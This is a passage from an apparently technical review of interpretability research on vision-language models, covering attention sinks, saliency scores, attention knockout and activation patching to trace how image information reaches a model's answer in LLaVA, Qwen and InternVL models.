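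In BERT, the weights were most misleading for the few tokens that dominate the attention map. BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages, but the more attention this marker got, the shorter its vector tended to be (correlation −0.69). For ordinary tokens the correlation between weight and vector length was −0.06, so the weight is a reasonable guide to the size of most contributions. Saliency scores handle differences in vector length better than raw attention or plain rollout, since their gradient takes the value vector into account.

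### Attention sinks in the image

The separator token in BERT is an attention sink. One explanation for sinks is that softmax forces the attention weights in each row to sum to one, even when no token is useful to the head. Attention to a token with a short value vector does little harm because it adds little to the head's output. In language models, the first token of the sequence is often the sink.

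Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found sinks among the image tokens too. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches, mostly in the background, got high attention whether the model was processing "knife" or "cup". Their hidden states had extreme values in dimensions 1415 and 2533, as did that of the first token in the sequence. Kang and colleagues therefore call a token a sink if its value in either dimension is at least 20 times the root mean square of its hidden state.

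They then blocked text tokens from attending to the sinks among the image tokens, which had little effect on performance. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a significant drop. The sinks' contributions, measured with the vector lengths described above, were much smaller than those of other image tokens.

In heads that seemed to focus on the image, Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sinks, including those in the text, to the other image tokens. Accuracy on GQA rose from 62.0% to 63.5%. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on POPE. The content of a sink may be unimportant, but many heads seem to depend on placing attention there.

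#### Sinks that carry content

Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that the image contains two kinds of sink. Some arise inside the language model, and Kang and colleagues' test detects these. Others come from the vision encoder, which typically gives three to five patches per image unusually long vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, encoder sinks have their extreme values in different dimensions (982, 2494 and 3263), so a test based on the language model's dimensions misses them.

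Encoder sinks and language-model sinks both receive more attention than other image tokens. Over 1,000 image-question pairs, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, a language-model sink 1.27%, and any other image token 0.15%.

The encoder sinks do seem to hold a rough summary of the picture. Luo and colleagues isolated each image token inside the language model and translated its final state into words. In 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the sinks mostly produced words for the main object, and the other tokens did so much less often. The researchers also ran the model on 600 questions, with either only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens as visual input. With only the sinks, the model did well on questions that need an overall impression of a simple image. It did better without them on questions about details in crowded images.

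Kang and colleagues redistribute the freed attention in proportion to what each token already has, so an encoder sink that their test misses would get about seven times as much as an ordinary patch. Some of the improvement from redistribution could therefore come from stronger attention to these summary tokens rather than to the relevant objects.

Contrary to Luo and colleagues, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that the language model gives little attention to the encoder's sinks and develops its own. Both papers find different kinds of sink, but they disagree on how much attention the encoder's sinks receive.

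#### Where a sink's attention comes from

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence so far. It studies ten current models on V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large pictures. It defines an image sink as a token outside the queried object that gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were divided equally among the image tokens. Seven of the ten models had substantial sinks. Sinks seem to depend more on the language model than on the vision encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but use different language models, and sinks received 2% of the attention on the image in the first and 24% in the second.

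A position attracts attention through its key. Zhang and colleagues found that, after subtracting the average image key, the keys of image sinks point in nearly the same direction as that of the main text sink. When they gave that text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

They then removed this direction from the image sinks' keys but left the values unchanged. In four models, the attention returned to the text sink instead of spreading over the image, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Before the removal, at the layer where the image sinks were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by vector length.

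This is a serious problem for flows based on raw attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the text sink's share of the question's attention rose from 57% to 67% after the edit. Taken alone, that rise would suggest that the edited model relies less on the image, but 99% of the answers stayed the same.

Some image sinks do affect the output, though, so analysts need to check what a sink contributes before discarding it. In most layers of the Gemma-4 models, a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the question often can't reach the text sink. A few image tokens act as sinks instead. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, and removing these sinks changed the model's output noticeably.

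### "Image token" names a place

The flows are named after positions, but by the middle layers a position also holds information from other positions. For example, an encoder sink token from a patch of background can hold "cat". By contrast, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that the language model's image sinks are nearly the same for different pictures, with a similarity above 0.95 before the first layer. An image token may therefore summarise the whole picture or hold almost no information about it.

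Small amounts of mixing add up across layers. If a position kept 90% of its content in each layer and took the rest from other positions, only about 19% of its original content would remain after 16 layers. This calculation shares rollout's assumption that content blends in proportion.

Real models may mix less than this suggests. Ferrando and colleagues review earlier work on BERT in which a linear map could recover the original token's identity from later hidden states, even though attention had mixed in a lot of context. Other work they cite found that the residual connection contributes more than attention does, so a position tends to keep much of its earlier content. These results are for text encoders, and a state that identifies its original token can also contain other information.

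In LLaVA, the causal mask makes the image label more reliable than the text label. Image tokens can't hold anything from the question, so any prompt-specific information in a visual-to-target link must be about the image, though not necessarily about the patch in that position. Text tokens can hold image information, which the text-to-target flow counts as text. In this respect, attention scores are more likely to understate the image's contribution than to overstate it, while sinks have the opposite effect on raw attention.

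### Feed-forward layers and confident answers

Attention delivers a vector to a position, and the feed-forward layer then transforms it in a way that isn't proportional to the input. For example, a unit might output $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$, where $a$ is evidence of red from the door patch and $b$ is a signal from the question that a colour is wanted. With $a=b=0.6$, the output is 0.2, and deleting the attention link that carries either signal reduces it to zero. With $a=b=0.4$, the output is already zero, so deleting either link changes nothing. The attention weights could be the same in both cases, because $a$ and $b$ also depend on the value vectors.

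Saliency scores can differ between these cases because the gradient passes through the feed-forward layer. But at $a=b=0.4$, the gradient is zero for both links, even though raising both signals together by a half would switch the unit on.

Saliency scores also shrink as the model becomes certain, so they can greatly understate a link's influence. Suppose the model chooses between "red" and "blue", and a single link supplies the entire 6.9-logit lead of "red". The probability of "red" is then 0.999 and the loss is 0.001. Deleting the link would leave the two answers tied and raise the loss to 0.69. The saliency score multiplies the link's contribution of 6.9 by the slope of the loss, which is 0.001, so it predicts a rise of about 0.007, a hundred times too small.

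Using the difference between the two logits instead of the loss avoids this error, but it doesn't help with units inside the model that have themselves switched off or levelled off.

### High visual attention in wrong answers

People often assume that a model hallucinates, or describes things that aren't in the picture, because it attends too little to the image. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring the total attention from the current position to all image tokens in each layer, averaged over heads.

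In one example, LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" with a probability of 0.58 to the question "Is the cricket bat under the batter's body?" The correct answer was "no". "Yes" overtook "no" in the intermediate layers while attention to the image was still high, and that attention peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

Cao and colleagues then took questions from MME-Hall, a set of yes-or-no questions about the existence, number, position and colour of objects, and kept the ones where the model hallucinated. For each question, they read off the answer the model favoured at particular layers. At the layer with the most attention to the image, the favoured answer was correct in only 7.7% of cases. At the layer where attention varied least between neighbouring image patches, it was correct in 43% of cases.

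This evidence shows that a model can attend strongly to an image and still get the answer wrong. The layer analysis includes only wrong answers, so it can't establish whether the amount of attention separates them from right ones without a comparison of attention totals in both groups. The 7.7% is also hard to interpret. The final answer is wrong in all these cases, so any layer close to the output will usually favour the wrong answer too, however strongly it attends to the image. And 43% is a modest result for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get half of them right.

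In another experiment, Cao and colleagues reduced hallucination by subtracting part of an intermediate layer's prediction from the final prediction. On a captioning test, the hallucination score fell from 32.7 to 30.4 when they chose that layer by total visual attention, to 29.0 when they always used layer 20, and to 26.2 when they chose it by their own measure of sharpness. Choosing the layer by total attention therefore worked less well than always using the same layer.

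Sinks could explain part of this. The total includes attention to image sinks, so it can be high even when the model uses very little information from the image. A sink also makes a sharp peak in the attention map, so the sharpness measure may partly detect sinks, though Cao and colleagues don't test this.

### What attention scores are still good for

Attention maps can still point to the right part of an image once the sinks are removed. When Zhang and colleagues removed strong sinks from four models, the most-attended image token went from never being on the queried object to being on it in 16% to 72% of pictures, depending on the model. The object received no more attention than before, but the sinks no longer outranked it.

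Zhang and colleagues used these maps to choose a region to enlarge when a model became uncertain. On V\* questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged region missed the object 78% of the time with the raw map and 10% of the time with the cleaned one. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, enlarging a region raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with raw maps and 4.1 points with cleaned ones. Here attention is used only to choose where to look, and the enlarged region then gives the model new visual evidence.

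Flow analysis can use attention in the same way, as a source of hypotheses that takes little compute. One run of the model gives the attention weights for every link, whereas testing each link from LLaVA's 576 image tokens to the target position separately in all 32 layers would take 18,432 runs per question. *SAGE* (2026) finds that early and final layers attend to nearly the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt, so the middle layers are a better place to look for links specific to a question.

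A shortlist based on attention alone would leave out the door patch from the earlier example, which had a weight of 0.1. The shortlist should therefore also include links with high saliency scores and some links chosen at random. The analyst can then block these links and see whether the answer changes.

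## Blocking one flow at a time

Attention knockout tests whether a model's answer depends on particular attention links. A researcher runs the model normally, records the probability of its answer, and then runs it again on the same image and question with some links blocked. If "red" becomes much less likely when the target position can't attend to the image tokens, the model was relying on those links. Geva and colleagues developed the method to study how text models recall facts, and several groups have since applied it to vision-language models.

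### The procedure

The block works through the mask. A knockout adds minus infinity to the scores of chosen links before the softmax, just as the causal mask does for later positions. Let $R$ be the positions that should stop reading and $S$ the sources they should stop reading from. In each blocked layer, the mask becomes

$$M_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j>i,\ \text{or if } i\in R \text{ and } j\in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

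where $i$ is the reading position and $j$ the source. To block the visual-to-target flow, $R$ holds only the target position and $S$ all the image tokens. For the visual-to-text flow, $R$ holds the text tokens instead.

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues measure the effect as a relative change in the answer's probability:

$$\text{change}=\frac{p_2-p_1}{p_1}\times 100\%$$

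Here $p_1$ is the probability before the block and $p_2$ the probability after it. If the probability of "red" falls from 0.9 to 0.63, the change is −30%, but "red" is still the model's answer, so counting correct answers would show no effect. An average change of −30% could mean that every answer lost 30% of its probability or that three answers in ten lost nearly all of theirs.

A block stops positions from receiving more information through the blocked links but doesn't remove what they have already received. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), for example, the image tokens and all states computed before the intervention stay in place. If a researcher blocks links only from layer 20 onward, "door" still holds any information it received from the image in layer 10.

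Knockout therefore shows whether the model can produce the same answer without a set of links. If the answer doesn't change, the links may still carry information about the door in a normal run, because the model may also get that information from somewhere else.

### Choosing the layers

Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because the same position can read the same image tokens one layer later. Zhang and colleagues therefore block nine neighbouring layers at a time and move this window through the model. A drop plotted at layer 10 is the effect of blocking layers 6 to 14. They also tried windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 15 layers on one type of question. The same flows mattered each time, but wider windows caused larger drops and made separate stages look like one.

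Blocking a flow at every layer shows whether the model depends on it, but not at which layers. Blocking it from some layer onward shows how early the necessary information has been transferred, and leaving it open at only a few layers shows whether those layers are enough.

Blocking the visual-to-text flow in the last layer alone must leave a one-token answer exactly the same, so it is an easy way to check the code.

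### Where the freed attention goes

Because of the softmax, blocking some sources raises the attention on all the others. If the blocked sources held a share $b$ of a position's attention, each remaining weight is multiplied by $1/(1-b)$. Blocking the image therefore multiplies the other weights by 1.25 if the image held 20% of the attention, and by 5 if it held 80%. This is exact only in the first blocked layer, since later scores depend on the altered hidden states. A worse answer may then come from losing the image or from the increased attention on everything else.

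Kim and colleagues replace the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 other photographs. A head can still attend to the image positions, but it gets no information specific to this image from them.

Another option is to keep the total attention fixed and destroy only its pattern. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied models that have to match a marked shape in one image with one of four candidates in a second image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 heads seemed to make the comparison by letting tokens of the second image attend to the first. Blocking those links lowered accuracy on nameless squiggles by 15.2 percentage points, from about 41% to close to the 25% expected from guessing.

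Zhang then kept the total attention from these heads to the first image fixed, but spread it evenly or shuffled it. Across two models, accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points on the squiggles and on matching points between photographs of the same scene. Doing the same to random heads, or to other heads with a similar amount of attention, lowered accuracy by at most 7 points. Changes in total attention therefore can't explain most of the drop. The comparison with other heads matters as much as the fixed total, because disturbing any 32 heads might have lowered accuracy.

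### Short answers in four LLaVA models

Zhang and colleagues blocked all three flows in LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and a version of LLaVA built on Llama 3. They used six types of question from GQA.

| Type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
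| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| Compare | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| Logic | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
| Position | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

They chose question types on which LLaVA-1.5-13B was more than 80% accurate, and for each model they analysed only the questions it answered correctly. The results therefore describe correct answers to fairly easy questions. Since every answer starts out correct, almost any disturbance will lower the scores.

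For LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, the main results were:

| Blocked flow | Where it mattered | Change in answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-to-text | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average over the six types |
| Visual-to-text | Around layer 10 | About −21% on four types, less on comparison and logic |
| Text-to-target | Middle layers | Down on all six types, by up to about 30% |
| Visual-to-target | Nowhere clearly | Very little, with a slight drop on position questions |

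Blocking the target position's attention to itself also changed almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that image information enters the question in the lower layers and moves from the question to the target position in the middle layers.

The text-to-target result alone doesn't prove that the question tokens carry image information. Blocking that flow also cuts the target position off from the question itself, so the answer's probability would fall even if the question tokens held nothing from the image. The visual-to-text blocks supply the missing evidence because they leave the wording of the question intact.

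Zhang and colleagues divided the image patches into those that contain the objects named in the question and the rest. Cutting the question off from the rest caused most of the early drop, and cutting it off from the object patches caused most of the drop near layer 10. They interpret this as two stages, in which the question tokens first receive information about the whole scene and later about the objects named in the question.

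The evidence for the later stage is stronger than for the earlier one. At that depth, blocking the relevant patches did more damage than blocking the rest of the image, even though the relevant patches are normally the smaller group and blocking them frees less attention. A comparison with blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches would have made the evidence stronger.

There are several reasons to doubt that the early drop reflects a loss of information about the scene. A nine-layer window includes the model's first layer only when its centre is at layers 0 to 4, which is where the drop appears, so an unusual first layer could cause much of it. The drop was also much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Fan and colleagues' test on that model, described earlier, suggests that early blocking does damage by disrupting the attention pattern. Using their averaged keys and values, Kim and colleagues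 found that early heads in the LLaVA models attended strongly to the image but didn't matter for the answer, though the task was only to name the main object.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out the encoder's sink tokens as the cause of the two drops. When they blocked every image token except the sinks (about 3 per image), the two stages looked the same as before.

The other three models showed similar patterns, except that the Llama 3 version had one visual-to-text drop instead of two. In that model, separating the patches still revealed an earlier stage for the background and a later one for the relevant objects. The researchers also deleted all image tokens from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B. The model kept its accuracy on six datasets and ran about 40% faster, so for these questions no position needed further access to the image after the middle of the network.

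### Naming and describing objects

Neo and colleagues got a different result for the direct route. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B about objects in 4,318 photographs, keeping only those where the model recognised the object when it was visible but failed when noise covered it. This filter excludes objects the model could guess from the rest of the scene.

They first located the information by replacing image tokens with an average token. Replacing the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens, removed the object from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. On 100 hand-written questions such as "What is on the bed?", the same replacement made 87% of the correct answers wrong. Replacing the encoder's sinks changed only 5% of the descriptions and 3% of the answers.

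Then they blocked links from the object's tokens to the last position. Recognition suffered most when they blocked these links in the middle-to-late layers. Blocking links from the object's tokens to the last row of image tokens had little effect, so the model doesn't seem to collect the object's identity in that row before passing it on.

These findings conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 can still answer well when the last position's links to the image are blocked, whereas Neo and colleagues found that blocking that position's links to the object makes the answers worse. Model size probably doesn't explain this, because Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model that Neo and colleagues used. But Zhang and colleagues mostly asked the model to choose between options or judge a statement, while Neo and colleagues asked it to recognise an object.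 Knockout alone can't settle whether this difference in tasks explains the conflict. Experiments that swap hidden states between runs have helped more.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blocked every token after the image from attending to the object's tokens, one group of layers at a time. This closes the direct and text-mediated routes together. In LLaVA models, blocking the early-to-middle layers hurt localization, while blocking later layers made little difference. Late direct links therefore seem unnecessary for locating an object, unlike in the recognition task.

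In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) examined full descriptions. They prompted InternVL2-76B, an 80-layer model, to "describe the image" for each of 80 photographs. Another language model listed the objects in the normal description and in the one written under a knockout, and they scored the overlap between the lists as F1, from 0 to 1. These lists are noisy, so even knockouts in late layers, which barely affected the descriptions, gave an F1 of only about 0.8.

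When the generated words could not attend to the image in any layer, the descriptions still made sense and F1 was 0.4. The model kept the main objects but lost details. For a picture of pigeons around a half-eaten bagel, it still mentioned a pigeon but left out the bagel and a plastic spoon. When the prompt tokens could not attend to the image, F1 was 0. The model apologised that it couldn't describe images, or kept repeating "I'm sorry".

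Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the prompt tokens hold a compressed description of the image. The 0.4 supports this well, since the generated words had no other source of information about the image. The zero is harder to interpret. Their scheme has only image, query and generated tokens, so the last prompt position, which predicts the first word of the reply, presumably counts as a query token. Without access to the image, that position may start an apology, and later words may continue it even though they can attend to the image.

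Because of the grouping, we also can't use their results to decide between Zhang and colleagues and Neo and colleagues. Blocking the generated tokens leaves open the links from the image to the last prompt position, and would change nothing for a one-word answer.

The compressed description also seems to leave out much of what a later question might need. Kaduri and colleagues had the model process a picture with the prompt "describe the image", kept only the query tokens, and then asked yes-or-no questions, for which guessing gives 50%. The model answered 73.5% of questions about scene type correctly, but only 46.7% about colour. Adding the 5% of image tokens with the most attention raised the colour score to 80%, compared with 86.7% for the full image.

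They also found that when the model had access to the image only in the middle layers (20 to 40), F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the ceiling, whichever tokens they blocked in the other layers. This is further evidence that early access to the image may matter less than the large early drop in LLaVA suggests.

### Which text tokens pass the image on

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the question separately and found that different text tokens play different roles. For questions like "wood or metal?", the target position depended mainly on the answer options. Blocking its links to the correct option lowered the probability of the right answer, while blocking its links to the wrong option raised it. The rest of the question had little direct effect on the target position, but it affected the options in lower layers, before information flowed from them to the target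 position.

The correct option was much less important when the options came in the middle of the sentence, as in "to the right or to the left of the bed". The causal mask explains this, because "right" comes before "bed" and can't yet include information about where the bed is.

In video, too, visual and text information combine mainly at the answer options. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos with two Italian descriptions, one correct and one with a small error. They used 1,600 pairs each for spatial, causal and temporal relations. They blocked attention to the video in every layer at once and took the description with the higher probability as the model's choice. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

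| Text cut off from the video | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA, spatial | LLaVA, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to choose | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| All of the user's text | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| The response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Without any video, the models scored 13 to 19 points lower on these pairs. Blocking the user's text from attending to the video therefore removed more than 80% of the video's benefit, even though the response could still attend to every frame.

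The design does favour this result. Each response contained a full description that had also appeared among the options, so the model could score it by comparing it with that earlier copy, which already carried information from the video. The model would have no such copy if it had to produce an answer absent from the prompt.

Accuracy also does not reflect all the changes that blocking causes. Cutting the instruction off from the video changed 8.2% of Qwen's spatial answers, but about as many became right as became wrong. The effects of blocking on temporal pairs are hard to interpret. Even with the full video, the models scored below chance, and only 13% and 17% on pairs built around "while", apparently because of a bias toward certain wordings.

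Image information can even reach the answer through the text of a different question. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Read Together, Answer Apart*, put up to 16 questions about one picture into a single prompt. Models then correctly answered some questions that they had got wrong when asked alone. To test whether the earlier questions helped by carrying information from the image, the researchers blocked only the links from the image to those questions. They held the earlier answers fixed, so the compared runs differed only in the mask. The current question could still attend to both the earlier questions' text and the image itself.

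Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 points overall. The loss ranged from 0.07 points to 4.05 points in Qwen3-VL-32B. It was larger for later questions (1.06 points for questions 2 to 5, 2.56 points for questions 11 to 16), as one would expect if each earlier question added some information about the scene.

Guo and colleagues then repeated the block in windows of layers, each about a sixth of the model's depth. The most sensitive window was usually at or somewhat before the middle of the network, and blocking there undid 13.8% to 33.8% of the corrections that the earlier questions had produced. Among comparison questions, which the model answered correctly with or without the earlier questions, the block made at most 6.3% of the answers wrong.

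This comparison group isn't a perfect match, because an answer that the model gets right only with help is probably borderline, and any disturbance could make it wrong. But blocking deep layers undid at most 5% of the same repaired answers, which suggests that this fragility isn't the main cause.

In the tests by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the role label relayed the image information. They asked the same question every time, with no answer options and no word like "door" or "wood" that the model could connect with a particular part of the image. The tokens that relay image information may therefore depend on which words in the prompt refer to something the model can look for in the image.

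### When the answer survives or improves

The clearest evidence that a harmless block can be misleading comes from individual heads. Kim and colleagues removed the image information from one head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's score. The model clearly gets the answer from the image through some of these heads, so the small effects don't mean that hardly any head matters.

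They therefore removed many heads together. For each image, they disabled a random 75% of the model's 1,024 heads, did this 10,000 times with different selections, and fitted a linear model:

$$\hat{\pi}(x)=x^{\top}\theta+b$$

The vector $x$ has a 1 for each intact head and a 0 for each disabled one. The score $\pi$ is 0 when all heads are disabled and 1 when all are intact, and $\theta$ gives each head's estimated contribution. The predicted and actual scores had a correlation above 0.88 in all ten models tested. The method takes about 0.8 GPU-hours per image for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

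The heads with the largest contributions were mostly in middle and late layers, and their contributions did not correlate significantly with how much they attended to the image. The models also had a lot of spare capacity. Restoring 80% of the score took relatively few heads, but bringing it below 20% required disabling many more, and this gap grew with model size. Larger models may therefore look less dependent on any particular link.

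Whole flows can be dispensable in the same way. Qwen3-VL-4B still recognised simple shapes 100% of the time when Salazar and colleagues blocked any one of the three flows, although it scored only 24.5% without the image.

Blocking some attention links can improve answers. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* describes a method that stops text tokens from attending to image tokens that seem irrelevant to the question. It runs the model for one step and records the attention between each image token and the text in each layer. Relevant tokens tend to stand out in a few layers, so the method blocks the text's access to tokens whose attention is spread most evenly across layers. Image tokens can still attend to one another.

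The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions about small objects (V\*), everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) and counting (CountBench). The control blocks cover the same share of image tokens.

| Blocked image tokens | V\* | RealWorldQA | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 55.6 | 47.0 |
| Tokens ranked as irrelevant | 50.3 | 60.5 | 50.1 |
| Random tokens | 40.3 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| Tokens ranked as important | 38.7 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

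The controls show that the benefit depends on which tokens are blocked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved, from 78.5% to 84.8% on V\*. The paper's larger claim about what such blocks could achieve rests on a separate test, in which the researchers tried several block sizes for each image and counted the answer as correct if any of them worked. RealWorldQA accuracy rose to 61.6%, but repeated attempts would raise the score somewhat even if the blocks changed answers at random.

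An attention link can carry information about the image and still make the answer worse, for instance by bringing in the colour of a neighbouring car when the question is about the door. Blocking a whole flow removes these harmful links along with the useful ones. If their effects cancel, the answer's probability hardly changes, even though many of the blocked links influenced it.

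## Swapping hidden states to find the route in use

Blocking a flow shows whether a model can answer without it, but not whether the model relied on it before the block. Activation patching tests for that reliance by leaving every flow open and changing the tokens' hidden states. A researcher runs the model on two images with the same question, copies hidden states from one run into the other, and checks which image the answer matches.

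### The procedure

Take one photograph of a house with a red door and another with a blue door. The question, "What colour is the door?", is the same for both, so the two prompts line up token by token. The researcher runs the model on the blue door and saves every hidden state. Then they run it on the red door and, at a chosen layer $\ell$, overwrite the states of one group of tokens $G$ with the saved ones:

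$$h'_\ell(k)=\begin{cases}\tilde h_\ell(k) & \text{if } k\in G\\ h_\ell(k) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h_\ell(k)$ is the state at position $k$ in the red-door run, and $\tilde h_\ell(k)$ is the state at the same position in the blue-door run. The later layers then run normally. If patching the text tokens changes the answer from "red" to "blue", those tokens held the colour at that layer and the model used them to produce its answer.

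Salazar and colleagues measure the effect with a restoration score:

$$\text{restoration}=\frac{p_{\text{patch}}-p_{\text{red}}}{p_{\text{blue}}-p_{\text{red}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of the answer "blue": $p_{\text{red}}$ in the red-door run, $p_{\text{blue}}$ in the blue-door run and $p_{\text{patch}}$ in the red-door run after the patch. Suppose these are 0.02, 0.92 and 0.65. The score is (0.65 − 0.02) / (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.70, so the patch produced 70% of the change that a full swap of images would produce. They limit the score to between 0 and 1, and keep only pairs where the model answers both images correctly.

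The two routes should give different curves across the layers. If the model uses the direct route, patching the image tokens should affect the answer until late in the network, and patching the target position should affect it after that. Patching the text tokens should have no effect at any layer. If the model uses the text-mediated route, patching the image tokens should stop affecting the answer around the middle layers, where patching the text tokens should start to affect it.

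After a patch at one layer, information from the original image can still reach the text tokens in later layers. Salazar and colleagues therefore also patched all the text tokens in every layer at once. The text tokens then hold only information from the blue door and the image tokens hold only information from the red door, so the answer shows which set of tokens determines it.

### Recognition, relations and location

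They tested Qwen3-VL-4B on three tasks: naming an object (recognition), saying where one object is relative to another (relations), and saying where an object is in the picture (localisation). The synthetic images show coloured shapes on a white background, and the two images in each pair differ only in the property the question asks about. For relations and localisation in photographs, they flipped each picture horizontally, so "left" became "right". For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects and asked questions such as "What is the person holding?"

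The table shows how often the answer followed the text tokens when they patched those tokens in every layer.

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0% of 200 pairs | 3.3% of 61 pairs |
| Relations | 98.0% of 200 pairs | 91.4% of 959 pairs |
| Localisation | 0% of 200 pairs | 89.9% of 1,770 pairs |

The single-layer patching results are consistent with this. For recognition, patching the text tokens had no effect at any layer, while patching the image tokens still had an effect deep into the network. For relations, the effect passed from the image tokens to the text tokens and then to the target position.

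Localisation is unusual because the route depends on the picture even when the question is the same. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because a photograph usually contains several objects, so the model first has to find the one in the question. That is plausible, but photographs differ from shapes on a white background in many other ways. Adding irrelevant shapes to the synthetic localisation images would test the explanation more directly.

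The prompt can change the route too. When the prompt listed the possible answers ("Answer only with..."), patching the text tokens in the middle layers changed recognition answers, which it hadn't done without the list. Rewording the question without adding options left the main route the same. Accuracy on the synthetic images was 100% with or without the list, so added difficulty doesn't explain the change. Perhaps a listed word such as "circle" gives the model a text token to compare with the picture.

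InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern, with somewhat lower scores for the text tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B differed only in using the text-mediated route for localisation even on synthetic images. Its result for synthetic relations is weak evidence, because it answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without an image, and some of its correct pairs were probably luck.

For recognition, "direct" means only that the identity of the shape didn't come from the text tokens, as the 0% shows. The text tokens could still have helped the model find the shape. The two synthetic images in a recognition pair show different shapes in the same place, so if the text tokens carry information about where to look, the patch replaces that information with an identical copy and nothing changes.

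### Why blocking the route in use can do nothing

Salazar and colleagues then blocked each flow in every layer of the same model. In a separate test, they replaced the image with random noise and patched in the text states from a run with the real image. The first three columns of numbers give the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the last gives the accuracy with the noise image.

| Task and images | Visual-to-target blocked | Visual-to-text blocked | Text-to-target blocked | Noise image, real text states |
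|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Relations, synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Localisation, synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Recognition, photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 | 81.9% |
| Relations, photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 | 94.9% |
| Localisation, photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 | 95.8% |

Patching indicates that recognition uses the direct route, yet blocking the visual-to-target flow doesn't hurt recognition at all. The noise test suggests that this is because the text tokens hold enough information to name the object, even though they don't affect the answer when they conflict with the image. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model reroutes through the text when the direct route is closed.

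Blocking the target position's links to the image leaves every text state unchanged, because the text tokens come before the target and never attend to it. The text tokens must already have collected the information in the normal run, so "rerouting" changes only how the target position reads it. The model therefore makes a redundant copy of the answer, whether or not that copy is needed.

The redundancy also works in the other direction. On synthetic relations, 98% of answers followed the text, but blocking the visual-to-text flow lowered accuracy only from 100% to 89.5%, compared with 25% without any image. Most of the image's benefit therefore remained when the route the model normally seems to use was blocked. On relations in photographs, the same block removed about 60% of the benefit.

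The noise test's result depends somewhat on the scoring method. On synthetic localisation, the restoration score was only 0.08 although accuracy was 100%. The model's first choice was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which left little probability for the correct answer. The accuracy measure compared only "top", "bottom", "left" and "right", and the correct word always ranked highest of the four. The hidden states of the text tokens clearly contained the correct position, but not in a form that made the model give it as its answer.

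#### The leak through special tokens

If relations reach the target position through the text, blocking the text-to-target flow should lower performance about as much as blocking the visual-to-text flow. For photographs, blocking the text-to-target flow lowers performance by 1.5 points, and blocking the visual-to-text flow lowers it by 34.9. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the information may pass through special tokens, which they neither blocked nor patched, or that the model may fall back on the direct route.

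With the text-to-target flow blocked in every layer, the model still answered 83.6% of the relation questions about photographs correctly, which it could hardly do without information about which objects the questions concerned. The target position can't get that information directly from the question, or from the image tokens if the image comes first, as it usually does. The only remaining source is the special tokens that mark roles after the question. If they pass on information about the question, they can pass on image information as well.

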